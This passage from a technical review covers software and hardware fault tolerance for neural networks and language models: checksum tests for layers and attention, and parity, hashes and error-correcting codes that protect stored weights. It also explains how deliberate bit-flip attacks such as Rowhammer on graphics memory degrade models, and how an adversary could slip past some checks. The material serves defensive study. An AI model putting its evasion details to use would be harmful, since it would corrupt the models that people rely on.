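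### Choosing the multipliers

In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023) derive two conditions on the multipliers in v. One is that no multiplier may be zero, because an error in one weight or one output changes the checksum by the output error times the affected neuron's multiplier.

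An error in an input affects every neuron. If input j is too high by η during the main calculation but not during the prediction, the outputs change by η times column j of W. The checksum changes by η times the weighted sum of that column, so the program can detect the error only if this sum is not zero. For example, if a column contains the weights 1, −3 and 2 and all the multipliers are 1, the sum is zero and the program misses the error. With the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, the sum is 2 and the program detects the error.

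Optimised libraries process the neurons in blocks and reload the inputs for each block. A faulty load may then affect only one block, so v must meet the second condition in each block separately.

Unequal multipliers also make it less likely that two errors cancel. With the multipliers 1, 2 and 3, the correct checksum in the example is 72, and the wrong outputs 6, 8 and 16 give 70. An adversary with precise control could still keep the checksum at 72 by raising the first output by 2 and lowering the second by 1.

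A program that checks both a plain sum of the outputs and a sum weighted by position can find and correct a single error. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) attributes this method to Jou and Abraham, and *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) gives the formulas. For example, if the second output is 18 instead of 10, the plain sum is 8 too high and the weighted sum is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second output, and subtracting 8 corrects it.

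Correction can do harm if there are two errors. Suppose the outputs are 6, 10 and 18, with the first and third each 2 too high. The differences are 4 and 8, and their ratio is again 2, so the program changes the second output from 10 to 6. All three outputs are now wrong, but both checksums match. Stopping or recomputing is therefore safer than correcting when faults are deliberate.

### The cost for a fully connected layer

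For a matrix product AB = C, Huang and Abraham's method has a second check, A(Bw) = Cw, where w is a separate list of multipliers. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiply-accumulates, and each check adds about 30,000 operations. But in a fully connected layer, B is a single column of inputs, so the second check repeats the whole multiplication. Sharif and colleagues found that earlier work on networks had still used both checks, and they dropped the second.

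In the clothing classifier, the first fully connected layer has 24 neurons with 2352 inputs each, so it computes 56,448 products. The remaining check adds 2352 multiply-accumulates for the prediction and 24 for the outputs, about 4 per cent more. The column sums can be as large as 24 × 127 = 3048, so they need two bytes each, or 4.7 KB in total.

### Convolutions

Every output of a convolution is also a sum of products, so a similar test works. Sharif and colleagues use a version by Hari and others that predicts the total of all the layer's outputs. The designer first adds the filters together, weight by weight. During inference, the program adds up all the input values that each weight meets as the filter slides over the image. It then multiplies each sum by the matching combined weight and adds the results to get the expected total.

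For example, let the input be the row 1, 2, 3, 4 and let the two filters be (1, 2) and (3, −1). The first filter produces 5, 8 and 11, and the second produces 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 33. The combined filter is (4, 1). Its first weight is multiplied by 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and its second by 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. The predicted total is therefore 4 × 6 + 1 × 9 = 33.

If a fault ends the clothing classifier's filter loop after the first of 32 filters, the missing outputs change the total, so this check would almost certainly detect it. In the classifier's second convolutional layer, the check needs about 66,000 extra operations, or 2.4 per cent of the layer's 2.7 million multiply-accumulates. In the first layer, the overhead is about 14 per cent, because each output has only nine products and the program still has to add up all the outputs.

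Many small networks also use depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel of the input. These filters can't be combined because they are applied to different data. Sharif and colleagues instead predict the sum of all the outputs by multiplying each weight by the sum of the inputs it is applied to in its channel, then adding the results. If the second filter above processes a second channel with the values 2, 0, 1 and 3, it produces 6, −1 and 0. The total for both channels is 24 + 5 = 29. The prediction is (1 × 6 + 2 × 9) + (3 × 3 − 1 × 4), which is also 29.

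### The final steps of a layer

The checksum doesn't cover rescaling, the activation function or the clamp to 8 bits, because these steps aren't linear. Sharif and colleagues run these steps and the bias addition twice for each output. The program copies the sum, processes both copies and stores the first result. It then reads the stored value back, using a second copy of the buffer's address, and compares it with the second result.

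This comparison misses an error in the buffer position. If a fault changes the position from 7 to 3 before the store, the program reads the value back from the same wrong place. The program therefore also adds up the positions it writes to. For ten outputs at positions 0 to 9, the total should be 45, but this error would give 41.

The program keeps a second copy of each constant that every output uses and compares the two copies at the end of the layer. It sets a flag only after the last step, so an unset flag shows that the layer's code returned early.

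### Tests on four small networks

Sharif and colleagues tested four networks from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark suite for microcontrollers. One detects anomalies and consists mainly of fully connected layers. The others are convolutional networks for spoken wake words, video recognition and image classification. They added the checks to the CMSIS-NN library and ran the networks on a simulated RISC-V processor.

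The researchers simulated 200,000 runs for each configuration and flipped one bit in one register at a random moment in each run. They multiplied the share of runs with silent data corruption by the relative running time, measured by instruction count, because a slower program is exposed to random faults for longer. The table shows results for individual types of layer, in per cent.

| Layers | Protection | Silent data corruption | Extra running time |
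| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, anomaly detector | None | 35.37 | 0 |
| | Both checksums, duplicated instructions for the final steps | 0.0015 | 135.8 |
| | One checksum, final steps done twice | 0.0013 | 10.49 |
| Convolutional, wake-word network | None | 13.98 | 0 |
| | Checksum only | 1.313 | 3.391 |
| | Checksum, final steps done twice | 0.0252 | 13.78 |
| Depth-wise, wake-word network | None | 3.356 | 0 |
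| | Duplicated instructions throughout | 0.0021 | 152.1 |
| | Checksum, final steps done twice | 0.0034 | 61.16 |

The lowest rates correspond to only a few runs out of 200,000, so the small differences between them mean little. The differences in running time are much larger.

All the errors that escaped the checksum in the convolutional layers came from the final steps. Doing these steps twice removed about 98 per cent of the remaining errors but accounted for most of the extra running time. Protecting depth-wise layers adds more overhead, probably because they have few products per output.

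The next table shows the results for whole networks, in per cent. The older methods combine existing checksums with duplicated instructions.

| Network | Silent errors, no protection | Silent errors, full protection | Silent errors, selective protection | Extra time, older methods | Extra time, full protection | Extra time, selective protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | 35.54 | 0.195 | Not tested | 135.8 | 10.5 | Not tested |
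| Wake word | 17.49 | 0.029 | 1.22 | 45.1 | 23.5 | 11.3 |
| Video recognition | 13.71 | 0.175 | 0.95 | 48.9 | 24.6 | 12.6 |
| Image classification | 27.81 | 0.068 | 1.53 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 5.9 |

Most of the errors that remained under full protection came from code outside the layers, such as the routines that set up the network's inputs and outputs. The protection increased memory requirements by less than 5 per cent.

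The selective version omits checks that protect only individual outputs. Sharif and colleagues list the copies of the layer's constants among the omitted measures, but their explanation implies that the selective version keeps these copies and omits the duplicated final steps instead. The selective version let through far more silent errors than full protection, but few of them changed the chosen class. Wrong classifications fell from 2.4–7.9 per cent without protection to at most 0.0041 per cent, almost the same as with full protection.

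A device whose network might come from an adversary still needs the full version, because the LATCH backdoor attack described earlier requires only one altered byte.

### Skipped instructions

None of these simulations skipped an instruction, so the low error rates in the tables do not measure how well the test detects skips. The test should detect many single skips, because a missing product or an early exit changes the checksum, and a skip in one copy of the final steps makes the two results differ. But a fault that skips the call to a layer also skips that layer's checks, so the program still needs the layer flags described in the section on loops.

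In *Low Overhead SW-based HW Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications*, slides for a 2025 talk, Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier question whether random faults justify the extra computing time. They assume a memory error every 170 hours, ten inferences per second and a 10 per cent chance that an error changes the result. This gives about one wrong result in 61 million inferences. (The slides give one in 6 million because they count 360 seconds in an hour.) Spending the same time on a larger network might improve accuracy more, although the larger network wouldn't report any faults. The argument doesn't apply to an adversary, who can cause far more faults than chance would.

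### Rounding and tolerance

Large language models mostly use floating-point numbers, so the two sides of the test rarely agree exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The checksum test adds the same products in two different orders, so it has to allow for such differences.

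A traditional formula sets the tolerance by multiplying K, the number of products summed in each output, by u, the relative rounding step. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) points out that the formula is valid only if Ku is at most 0.01. For 4096 products, Ku is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven fraction bits. When the researchers used the formula with bfloat16, it caused false alarms on healthy machines.

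In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured the rounding differences instead. Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4096 × 4096 matrices on a graphics processor and extrapolated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million products. The table shows how many of 200 single-bit flips in the results the test detected at this tolerance.

| Flipped bit | Detected |
| --- | --- |
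| Sign | 156 |
| One of the upper four exponent bits | 166 |
| One of the lower four exponent bits | 138 |
| One of the upper four fraction bits | 10 |
| One of the lower three fraction bits | 0 |

The test detected 76 per cent of the exponent errors, short of the 90 per cent target Khosla had set beforehand. It missed errors smaller than its tolerance, which is about 13 for these matrices, where a typical output is about 21. The test detects a sign flip that turns 21 into −21, an error of 42, but misses one that turns 5 into −5, an error of 10. Flipping an exponent bit from one to zero shrinks a number, so the error can't be larger than the number itself. Flipping one of the lowest fraction bits changes a number by at most about 3 per cent, and the test always missed these errors, even with four flips.

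Khosla's analysis code also had the NaN problem described for softmax. It counted some of the largest errors as passes, which understated detection by up to 14 percentage points until an audit found the mistake.

Gao and colleagues calculate a new tolerance for each row from its mean, maximum and minimum. They saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. In bfloat16, their test detected every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit. On an Ascend 910B accelerator, the protected multiplication took 11.98 per cent longer on average.

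In Gao and colleagues' tests, detection became worse as the matrices grew. In one series, the detection rate for the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73 per cent to zero. The likely reason is that their tolerance grows faster than the actual rounding differences, from 48 times the size of those differences in small matrices to 158 times in large ones. Khosla found no such decline when the number of products per output rose from 512 to 8192.

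A program can detect much smaller errors if it checks the sums before rounding them to 16 bits. Accelerators usually add the products in 32-bit format, and Gao and colleagues estimate that a test at this stage is about 1000 times as sensitive as one after rounding. This test requires changes to the multiplication routine and doesn't cover errors in the rounding that follows.

### Attention layers

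A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer gives the current token a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the layer uses to average a third set of lists, called values. Because softmax isn't linear, an ordinary checksum has to test the matrix product that computes the scores separately from the one that averages the values.

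*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes one test for the whole attention layer. The method appends to each value list the sum of its entries. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the value lists are (2, 4) and (6, 10), the output is (5, 8.5), which adds up to 13.5. Averaging the sums 6 and 16 with the same weights also gives 13.5.

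In a simulated accelerator, the test detected between 96.9 and 98.9 per cent of single flipped bits in registers and missed at most 0.51 per cent. The rest were false alarms caused by faults in the checking circuit. The circuit increased the chip's area by an average of 4.55 per cent and its power consumption by 1.53 per cent. Titopoulos and colleagues assume that the data arrives from memory intact.

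These detection rates are hard to reconcile with the published formula, in which the output and the check use the same softmax weights. If an error in a score changes both weights to 0.5, the output becomes (4, 7) and both sums are 11, so the test misses the error. The rates would make sense if the researchers compared each checksum with the output of a fault-free run, which a deployed device can't do.

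*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with software for graphics processors. The program predicts a sum of scores with an ordinary checksum. Because eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, the product of the exponentials must equal e raised to that sum. For the scores 1, 0 and 2, the product should be e³, or about 20.1. If an error reduces the last score to 1, the product is about 7.4. The program also checks the softmax denominator against upper and lower limits and replaces it with an approximation if it falls outside them.

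When errors affected one bit in ten million, the test covered 92.5 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent for a traditional checksum. The whole scheme made attention 13.9 per cent slower on average. In simulations of four complete models, error detection added 4.7 per cent to the running time. The test's tolerance had to be set between 0.4 and 0.5, because lower values caused false alarms and higher values let some errors through.

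### Whole language models

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) compares the V-ABFT test with a simpler limit on the size of each output. A sum of products can't exceed the length of the input list times the length of the weight list, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 12) have lengths 5 and 13, so their sum of products, which is 63, can't exceed 65. The limit would detect an error that changes the 63 to 1000 but not one that changes it to 20.

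The researchers flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the outputs of linear layers in four models with about seven or eight billion weights. The simple limit detected 99 per cent as many faults as V-ABFT, and neither method raised a false alarm. Their similar detection rates suggest that in these layers a checksum with a wide tolerance detects few errors other than very large ones. Checksums slowed inference by about 6 to 13 per cent, and the limit slowed it by less than 5 per cent. The tests excluded the matrix products inside attention because the models' software combines them with other steps.

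In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the limit detected only 55 per cent as many faults as V-ABFT. In such a model, a small layer called a router selects which parts of the network process each token, and a slight error can change this selection.

Both methods also miss small errors that persist. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for every new token, so a wrong value in the cache can affect the rest of the text. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned off the cache, fewer faults changed the text, but the model had to recompute all the keys and values for each token.

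Some researchers reduce the overhead by correcting only the errors that matter. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied language models that use 8-bit integers, for which the checksum is exact. They found that layers followed by normalisation are the most sensitive to errors. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers according to its mean and spread, so one huge error changes all the other numbers. Other layers tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones.

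Their method therefore triggers a correction based on both the number and the size of the errors. In simulations, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. It needs an additional circuit that takes up 1.42 per cent of the chip's area and adds 1.79 per cent to its power consumption.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, use checksums only in layers that produce no more numbers than they receive. In three language models, this prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss caused by faults, while covering about 31 per cent of the work in matrix products. The 31 per cent figure is an estimate of the saving, since they did not measure running time.

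All these tests used artificial errors, mostly flipped bits. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* reports that single bit flips are a minority of the faults that arise in a graphics processor's circuits. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tested checksums on machines with real defects. In 32-bit floating point, the checksums raised frequent alarms on one faulty machine and few or none on the others.

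The researchers suggest three explanations. Many of the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance, or the checks may have reduced the load on the processors, and therefore the number of errors. The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix products, where this test can't detect them. The experiment involved training, so detection during inference could differ.

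## Redundancy in stored weights

Repeating an inference doesn't reveal a flipped bit in a stored weight, because every run reads the same wrong byte. A program can instead store extra information about the weights and use it to check them in memory. These checks don't detect errors in activations or arithmetic or, as Wang and colleagues point out, flipped bits in the code.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit signed integer, the top bit counts as −128 and the lowest as 1. The example neuron from the first section has a weight of 50 and a correct output of 50. The table shows some single-bit flips in that weight.

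| Flipped bit | Weight | Neuron's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 7 (sign bit) | −78 | 0 |
| 6 | 114 | 90 |
| 5 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 34 | 40 |
| 3 | 58 | 55 |
| 0 (lowest) | 51 | 51 |

### From image classifiers to language models

The first attacks of this kind sharply reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack in which 13 chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, which sorts pictures into 1000 classes, to below 0.2 per cent, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1 per cent. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reports a similar attack on the smaller MobileNetV2, where three flips were enough on average to reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

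A single bit flip can also ruin a language model with billions of weights. *SBFA* (2025) found 15 bits in the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B that could each push its score on a knowledge test below a critical level. The 8-bit version had three such bits. However, 8-bit models still store some values in floating point, and flipping a single bit in those values typically did the maximum damage.

Later attacks are harder to notice. *TFL* (2026) describes SilentStriker, which makes a model give fluent but wrong answers. The paper also discusses attacks that target particular outputs. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), bit flips chosen for a language model also cut the accuracy of vision-language models built on it by at least half.

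Compression can make a single bit flip corrupt more weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one flip changes one weight in an uncompressed layer but 70 in AWQ, a compressed format. In simulations of two formats where an error carries over into later blocks, one flip changed millions of weights.

Attackers can now flip bits in the memory of graphics processors as well. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of Nvidia graphics processors, which reduced the accuracy of networks by up to 80 per cent. Many of these processors have error-correcting memory, but *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that error correction is often off by default. It corrects one flip per codeword and detects two, but three or more can defeat it. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that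 error correction was enough to stop the first four attacks on graphics memory, but presents a new attack on processors that have it switched on.

### Parity, group sums and hashes

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen to make the total number of ones even. It detects any odd number of flips but misses any even number. A weight of 50 is 00110010 in binary, which has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes 10110010, or −78. The total, including the parity bit, is now five, so the program raises an alarm. If the lowest bit flips too, the weight becomes 10110011, or −77, the total is six, and the check passes.

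A parity bit for every 8-bit weight takes 12.5 per cent more memory. The program can avoid this by using the weight's lowest bit as the parity bit. For example, the upper seven bits of 50 contain three ones, so under even parity the lowest bit becomes 1 and the stored weight is 51.

RADAR uses less memory because it stores two bits for each group of weights. It adds up the weights and keeps the bits of the sum that stand for 128 and 256. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the first of these two bits. For the weights 50, −30, 20 and 100, the sum is 140 and the two bits are 1 and 0. If the top bit of 50 flips, the weight becomes −78, the sum becomes 12 and both bits are 0.

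HASHTAG computes an 8-bit hash from all the weights in a layer. The hash starts at zero. For each weight, HASHTAG XORs the hash with the weight, uses the result as an index into a shuffled list of all 256 byte values, and takes the entry there as the new hash.

A 2-bit version shows how errors spread. Suppose the list replaces 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 0, 3 and 1. The weights 1, 3 and 2 then give the running values 0, 1 and 1. If the second weight changes from 3 to 2, the running values become 0, 3 and 0, so the final hash is wrong. One wrong weight always changes the hash, because the list never gives the same result for two different numbers. A second wrong weight can hide the first only if it has one particular value, which in this example is 0 for the third weight. With 8-bit weights, the chance of this is 1 in 256.

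The table compares the three checks on the group of four weights.

| Fault | Parity bit for each weight | RADAR's two bits | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top bit of 50 flips | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Lowest bit of 50 flips | Alarm | Passes | Alarm |
| Top and lowest bits of 50 flip | Passes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Top bits of 50 and −30 flip | Alarm | Passes, because the changes cancel | Alarm in 255 of 256 cases |

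On ResNet-18, RADAR with groups of 512 weights detected about 9.6 of 10 bit flips chosen by an attacker. It needed 5.6 KB of storage and increased inference time by 1.83 per cent in a simulation. A 13-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard test for damaged data, would have needed 36.4 KB and increased inference time by 9.7 per cent. An attacker can avoid the top bits, but Li and colleagues found that this takes about 30 flips instead of 10 on a smaller network. Storing a third bit allows RADAR to detect those flips too.

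HASHTAG saves time by checking only the layers in which a flip would do the most harm. In tests on six networks, checking between one and five layers detected every attack. Each checked layer needs 257 bytes. For ResNet-18, the check took 0.7 milliseconds, a negligible fraction of the 20.9 seconds that the unprotected network needed on the board's main processor and about 0.4 per cent of the 198.5 milliseconds it needed on the graphics processor. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the program checks, but the attack in their tests was not designed to avoid them. An attacker who avoided those layers would escape the hash entirely, but would probably need more flips.

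### Minimum distance

Error-detecting codes give firmer guarantees. A code's minimum distance is the smallest number of bits in which any two of its codewords differ. If the minimum distance is d, then d − 1 or fewer flips cannot turn one codeword into another, so the program can detect them. Parity has a minimum distance of 2, so it is guaranteed to detect only a single flip.

Correcting a given number of flips requires a larger minimum distance than detecting them. Suppose a program stores each bit three times, so the only codewords are 000 and 111. If it reads 010, it can treat this as a single flip and restore 000. But two flips could also have turned 111 into 010, and the program would then restore the wrong codeword. With a minimum distance of 3, it can either detect up to two flips or correct one. In general, a code with minimum distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded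 down.

### DeepNcode: weights as codewords

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores each weight as a codeword of a Hamming code, a family of codes with a minimum distance of 3 or 4. A 4-bit weight then takes up 7 to 9 bits (75 to 125 per cent more memory), and an 8-bit weight takes up 12 to 14 bits (50 to 75 per cent more).

They first ran about 7500 simulated attacks on unprotected networks to decide which codeword should represent each number. In 8-bit networks, 80 per cent of the changed weights had a flipped top bit. They therefore gave numbers that differ only in the top bit codewords that differ in as many bits as possible. In the 7-bit code, for example, −1 is 1000110 and 7 is 0111001, so changing −1 to 7 takes seven flips instead of the one needed in an ordinary 4-bit weight.

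By their count, attacks on encoded networks need on average 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips with 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many with 8-bit weights. They took the weight changes from attacks on unprotected networks and counted how many flips the same changes would need in the code, but did not attack the encoded networks. An attacker who knows the code can choose changes that need fewer flips. For example, the codeword for 6 is 1110010, only three flips from the codeword for −1, and changing −1 to 6 does nearly as much harm as changing it to 7. The code therefore guarantees only that each changed weight takes at least three or four flips, depending on the version.

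### A code made of real numbers

*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds redundancy into the values of the weights, so the weights take up no extra memory. The method slightly adjusts a trained layer so that its weights satisfy a set of linear equations.

Suppose a layer has three neurons whose weights for one input are 1, 1 and −2. These weights add up to zero, and they still do after being multiplied by 1, 3 and 2 respectively, since 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. If the weights for every input add up to zero, the neurons' weighted sums also add up to zero, whatever the inputs. The program can therefore detect an error by checking that the layer's outputs add up to zero before the activation function. This test doesn't have to calculate a prediction, unlike the checksum test in the previous section.

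If the second weight changes from 1 to 5, the two sums become 4 and 12. Subtracting 4 from the second weight restores both sums to zero, but so does adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 3 from the second and 2 from the third. The program uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the correction with the smallest sum of absolute changes. That sum is 4 for the first correction and 6 for the second, so the program applies the first and restores the second weight to 1. This works well as long as only a few weights are wrong.

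The researchers first protected the 200,704 weights in the input layer of a network for handwritten digits. Up to 210 random errors in these weights left accuracy almost unchanged. They then protected the final layer, with only 5,120 weights, of a network for small colour pictures. The method again corrected up to 210 errors, or about 4 per cent.

Lu and colleagues were surprised that forcing the ten class scores to add up to zero did not harm accuracy. It does no harm because subtracting the average of the ten scores from each of them makes the total zero and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the first equation does not limit the probabilities the final layer can produce.

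The zero-sum check does not detect a wrong input, because the equation holds for any input. An adversary could also look for weight changes that satisfy all the equations. Rounding the adjusted weights to 8 bits would break the equations slightly, so a quantised network would need a tolerance or specially chosen integers. The tests used random errors of moderate size and did not measure how long a correction takes.

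### SANAI: check bits inside the weights

The software in *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) selects the layers most sensitive to errors and protects the top few bits of each weight in them with ordinary binary check bits. It writes the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no more memory.

The version for language models combines the top four bits of each of 12 weights into a 48-bit message and adds 88 check bits, which allow it to correct up to 12 flips. An attack that changes only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in each group, so the program can correct all of them, however many groups the attack hits. The check bits are stored in the less sensitive layers, which have room to protect at most about 48 per cent of the model's weights.

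Flipping ten sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The SilentStriker attack reduced the score from 70 to 37 per cent with 160 flips. SANAI restored the normal score in both cases. The researchers neither protected nor attacked the tables that convert words to numbers and back.

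The code also handles high rates of random errors. When 12 per cent of the bits in the protected layers of an image classifier flipped, accuracy fell from 95.1 to 93.1 per cent. When the layers that hold the check bits had the same error rate, accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent without protection.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed two small circuits that check weights as they move from memory to the arithmetic units. Design A takes 16 weights at a time. The upper seven bits of each weight make up the 112 data bits, and the lowest bits of 14 of the weights hold the check bits. Together they form a 126-bit codeword of a code with a minimum distance of 5. Any two codewords differ in at least five places, so up to four bit flips can't turn one into another. Five or more flips go undetected only if they produce another codeword.

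Design B multiplies each of the 16 weights by a secret +1 or −1 and adds the results. It divides the number line into numbered intervals of length 64 and checks whether the sum is in an even-numbered or odd-numbered one. Suppose the sum is 40, in interval 1 (32 to 95). If a flip of bit 6 adds 64, the sum becomes 104, in interval 2, and the circuit raises an alarm. If a flipped sign bit adds 128, the sum becomes 168, in interval 3, and the check passes because 3 is also odd. A flip of the lowest bit changes the sum by only 1, so it rarely moves the sum into another interval.

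The researchers injected 70,192 faults into each design, with 8774 for each bit position. The table shows the percentage that each design detected.

| Flipped bit | Design A | Design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (sign bit) | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 0 (lowest) | 100 | 1.4 |

Design B detected about 24 per cent of the faults over all bit positions. It would do worse against a deliberate attack, since attackers prefer the sign bit. Longer intervals would cover the sign bit but make the circuit miss more flips of bits 5 and 6. Design A is also slightly smaller, adding 0.41 per cent to the chip's logic area compared with 0.51 per cent for Design B.

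### What a secret key adds

Distance alone doesn't stop an adversary who knows the code, because they can change the data and the check bits together. With plain parity, flipping the top bit of a weight and its parity bit is enough. Velčický and colleagues similarly object that one extra fault in RADAR's stored group bits would defeat it. Li and colleagues assume that these bits are in on-chip memory that the attacker can't reach.

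One remedy is to keep the grouping of weights secret. RADAR forms its groups from weights that are far apart in memory, and the distance between them can be secret. SANAI shuffles the weights with a secret key before it assigns them to codewords. In a test with a lighter code that corrects up to four flips per codeword, the researchers flipped the same 500 bits of an image classifier with and without shuffling. Without shuffling, neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords had more than four errors, and accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent. With shuffling, no codeword had more than three errors and accuracy was 94.9 per cent.

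Shuffling doesn't help unprotected weights. In the same test on a 1000-class version of ResNet-18, the program corrected every codeword, but accuracy was 1.5 per cent. The code covered 10 per cent of the weights, and the attack had also hit the other 90 per cent.

Design A instead uses its key to XOR the check bits with a secret sequence. The researchers argue that this prevents an adversary from forging the check bits, but an adversary can still change them to match altered data without knowing the secret. Suppose a parity bit and its secret bit are both 1, so the memory holds 0. If the adversary flips one data bit, the correct parity becomes 0 and the memory should hold 1, so the adversary only has to flip the stored bit too. Design A's code has the same weakness, because certain patterns of five or more flips turn any valid block into another valid block, whatever the key.

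Encryption solves this problem because the adversary can't predict how a flip in the encrypted data will change the weights. Maji, Lee and colleagues, in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, combine encryption with parity. They use the lowest bit of each weight as its parity bit and encrypt the weights in blocks of 64. Each encryption step takes the bits at one position, such as the top bit, from all 64 weights. If a stored bit flips, decryption scrambles that whole set of bits, and each weight has an even chance of failing its parity check. The chance that all 64 pass is 0.5^64, or about one in 18 billion billion.

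The researchers built this into a chip that recognises thumbprints and made 100,000 attempts each to corrupt the weights, the inputs and the computation. The chip detected every attempt. The computation had a separate check for faults in the encryption circuit. Altogether, the protection added 5.9 per cent to the chip's area and 37 per cent to the energy for each multiply-accumulate.

### Between the check and the use

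A check is useful only if the weight is still correct when the program multiplies with it. A program that checks its weights only at start-up misses every later bit flip. Checking each layer just before it runs leaves much less time for an undetected flip, but the program usually reads the weights twice, once for the check and once for the computation. A faulty load during the computation can then return a wrong value after the check has passed. To catch this fault, the program can check each value after loading it for the multiplication.

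The table shows the estimated work for the clothing classifier from the earlier sections. The estimates are for a plain implementation that loads a weight for every multiplication.

| Time of check | Weights to check | Faults that escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once at start-up | About 71,000 in total | Any flip until the next restart |
| Before each layer | About 71,000 per picture | Flips while the layer runs, faulty loads |
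| At every load | About 3 million per picture | Faults after the weight has reached its register |

A software check at every load would therefore take about 42 times as much work as a check before each layer, so Maji and colleagues and the SANAI researchers do this check with circuits. As a compromise, RADAR checks weights as they move from main memory to the processor's cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and the program then computes with the checked copy. In software, an arithmetic code or a checksum over the layer's outputs also covers most of the gap between a weight's check and its use, because both test the result of the computation.

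Periodic checks rely on the attacker being slow. DeepNcode takes 0.31 milliseconds to decode the weights of a small network whose inference takes 0.83 milliseconds, so decoding before every inference would add 37 per cent. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every 1000 inferences, since an attacker would need at least 11 seconds for the necessary flips. (At the speed they assume, the correct figure is nearly two minutes. They seem to have multiplied by the number of flips per second instead of dividing by it.)

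Decoding the weights only occasionally appears to create a more serious problem, because the program must keep an unprotected decoded copy in memory between decodings. A single bit flip in that copy can change a weight until the next decoding replaces it. The second copy also takes memory that the reported overheads don't include.

### Recovery

After an alarm, the program can reload the weights, correct them or set them to zero. It also has to discard the current prediction if a corrupted weight has already entered the computation. This can happen with SANAI's circuits, which raise an alarm but don't hold back the data.

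Reloading corrupted weights is the safest choice if a clean copy exists. HASHTAG recommends it, and the chip by Maji and colleagues can request the data again and warn the user if the errors continue. A server can reload a model from disk, although this takes time. A microcontroller that reads its weights directly from flash may have no second copy.

Correction is faster and needs no clean copy, but it fails if there are too many errors. The code in Design A could correct two flips per block. When the researchers tested a correcting version with three flips, it changed 47 per cent of the blocks into wrong but valid ones without raising an alarm. They therefore use the circuit only for detection and leave correction to the software code, which can correct more errors. A program should write each corrected value back to memory, because otherwise new flips add to the old ones until the code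 can no longer correct them.

RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This works well because most weights are already close to zero, while a flipped top bit usually turns a small weight into a very large one. Ten chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent. Zeroing the affected groups raised it to 60.7 per cent with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3 per cent with groups of 128. Using smaller groups zeroes fewer good weights but requires more stored bits. Zeroing keeps a device working until it can reload the right weights, but it also lets an attacker delete hundreds of weights with one flip.

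## How protection is measured, and what a detected fault gives away

Published detection rates are hard to compare because researchers differ in what they count as a failure, which denominator they use and which programs they test. Wang, Thunig and Schirmeier (2024) point out in *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* that the field has no agreed set of test programs, so researchers borrow them from other areas.

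### Five rates from one experiment

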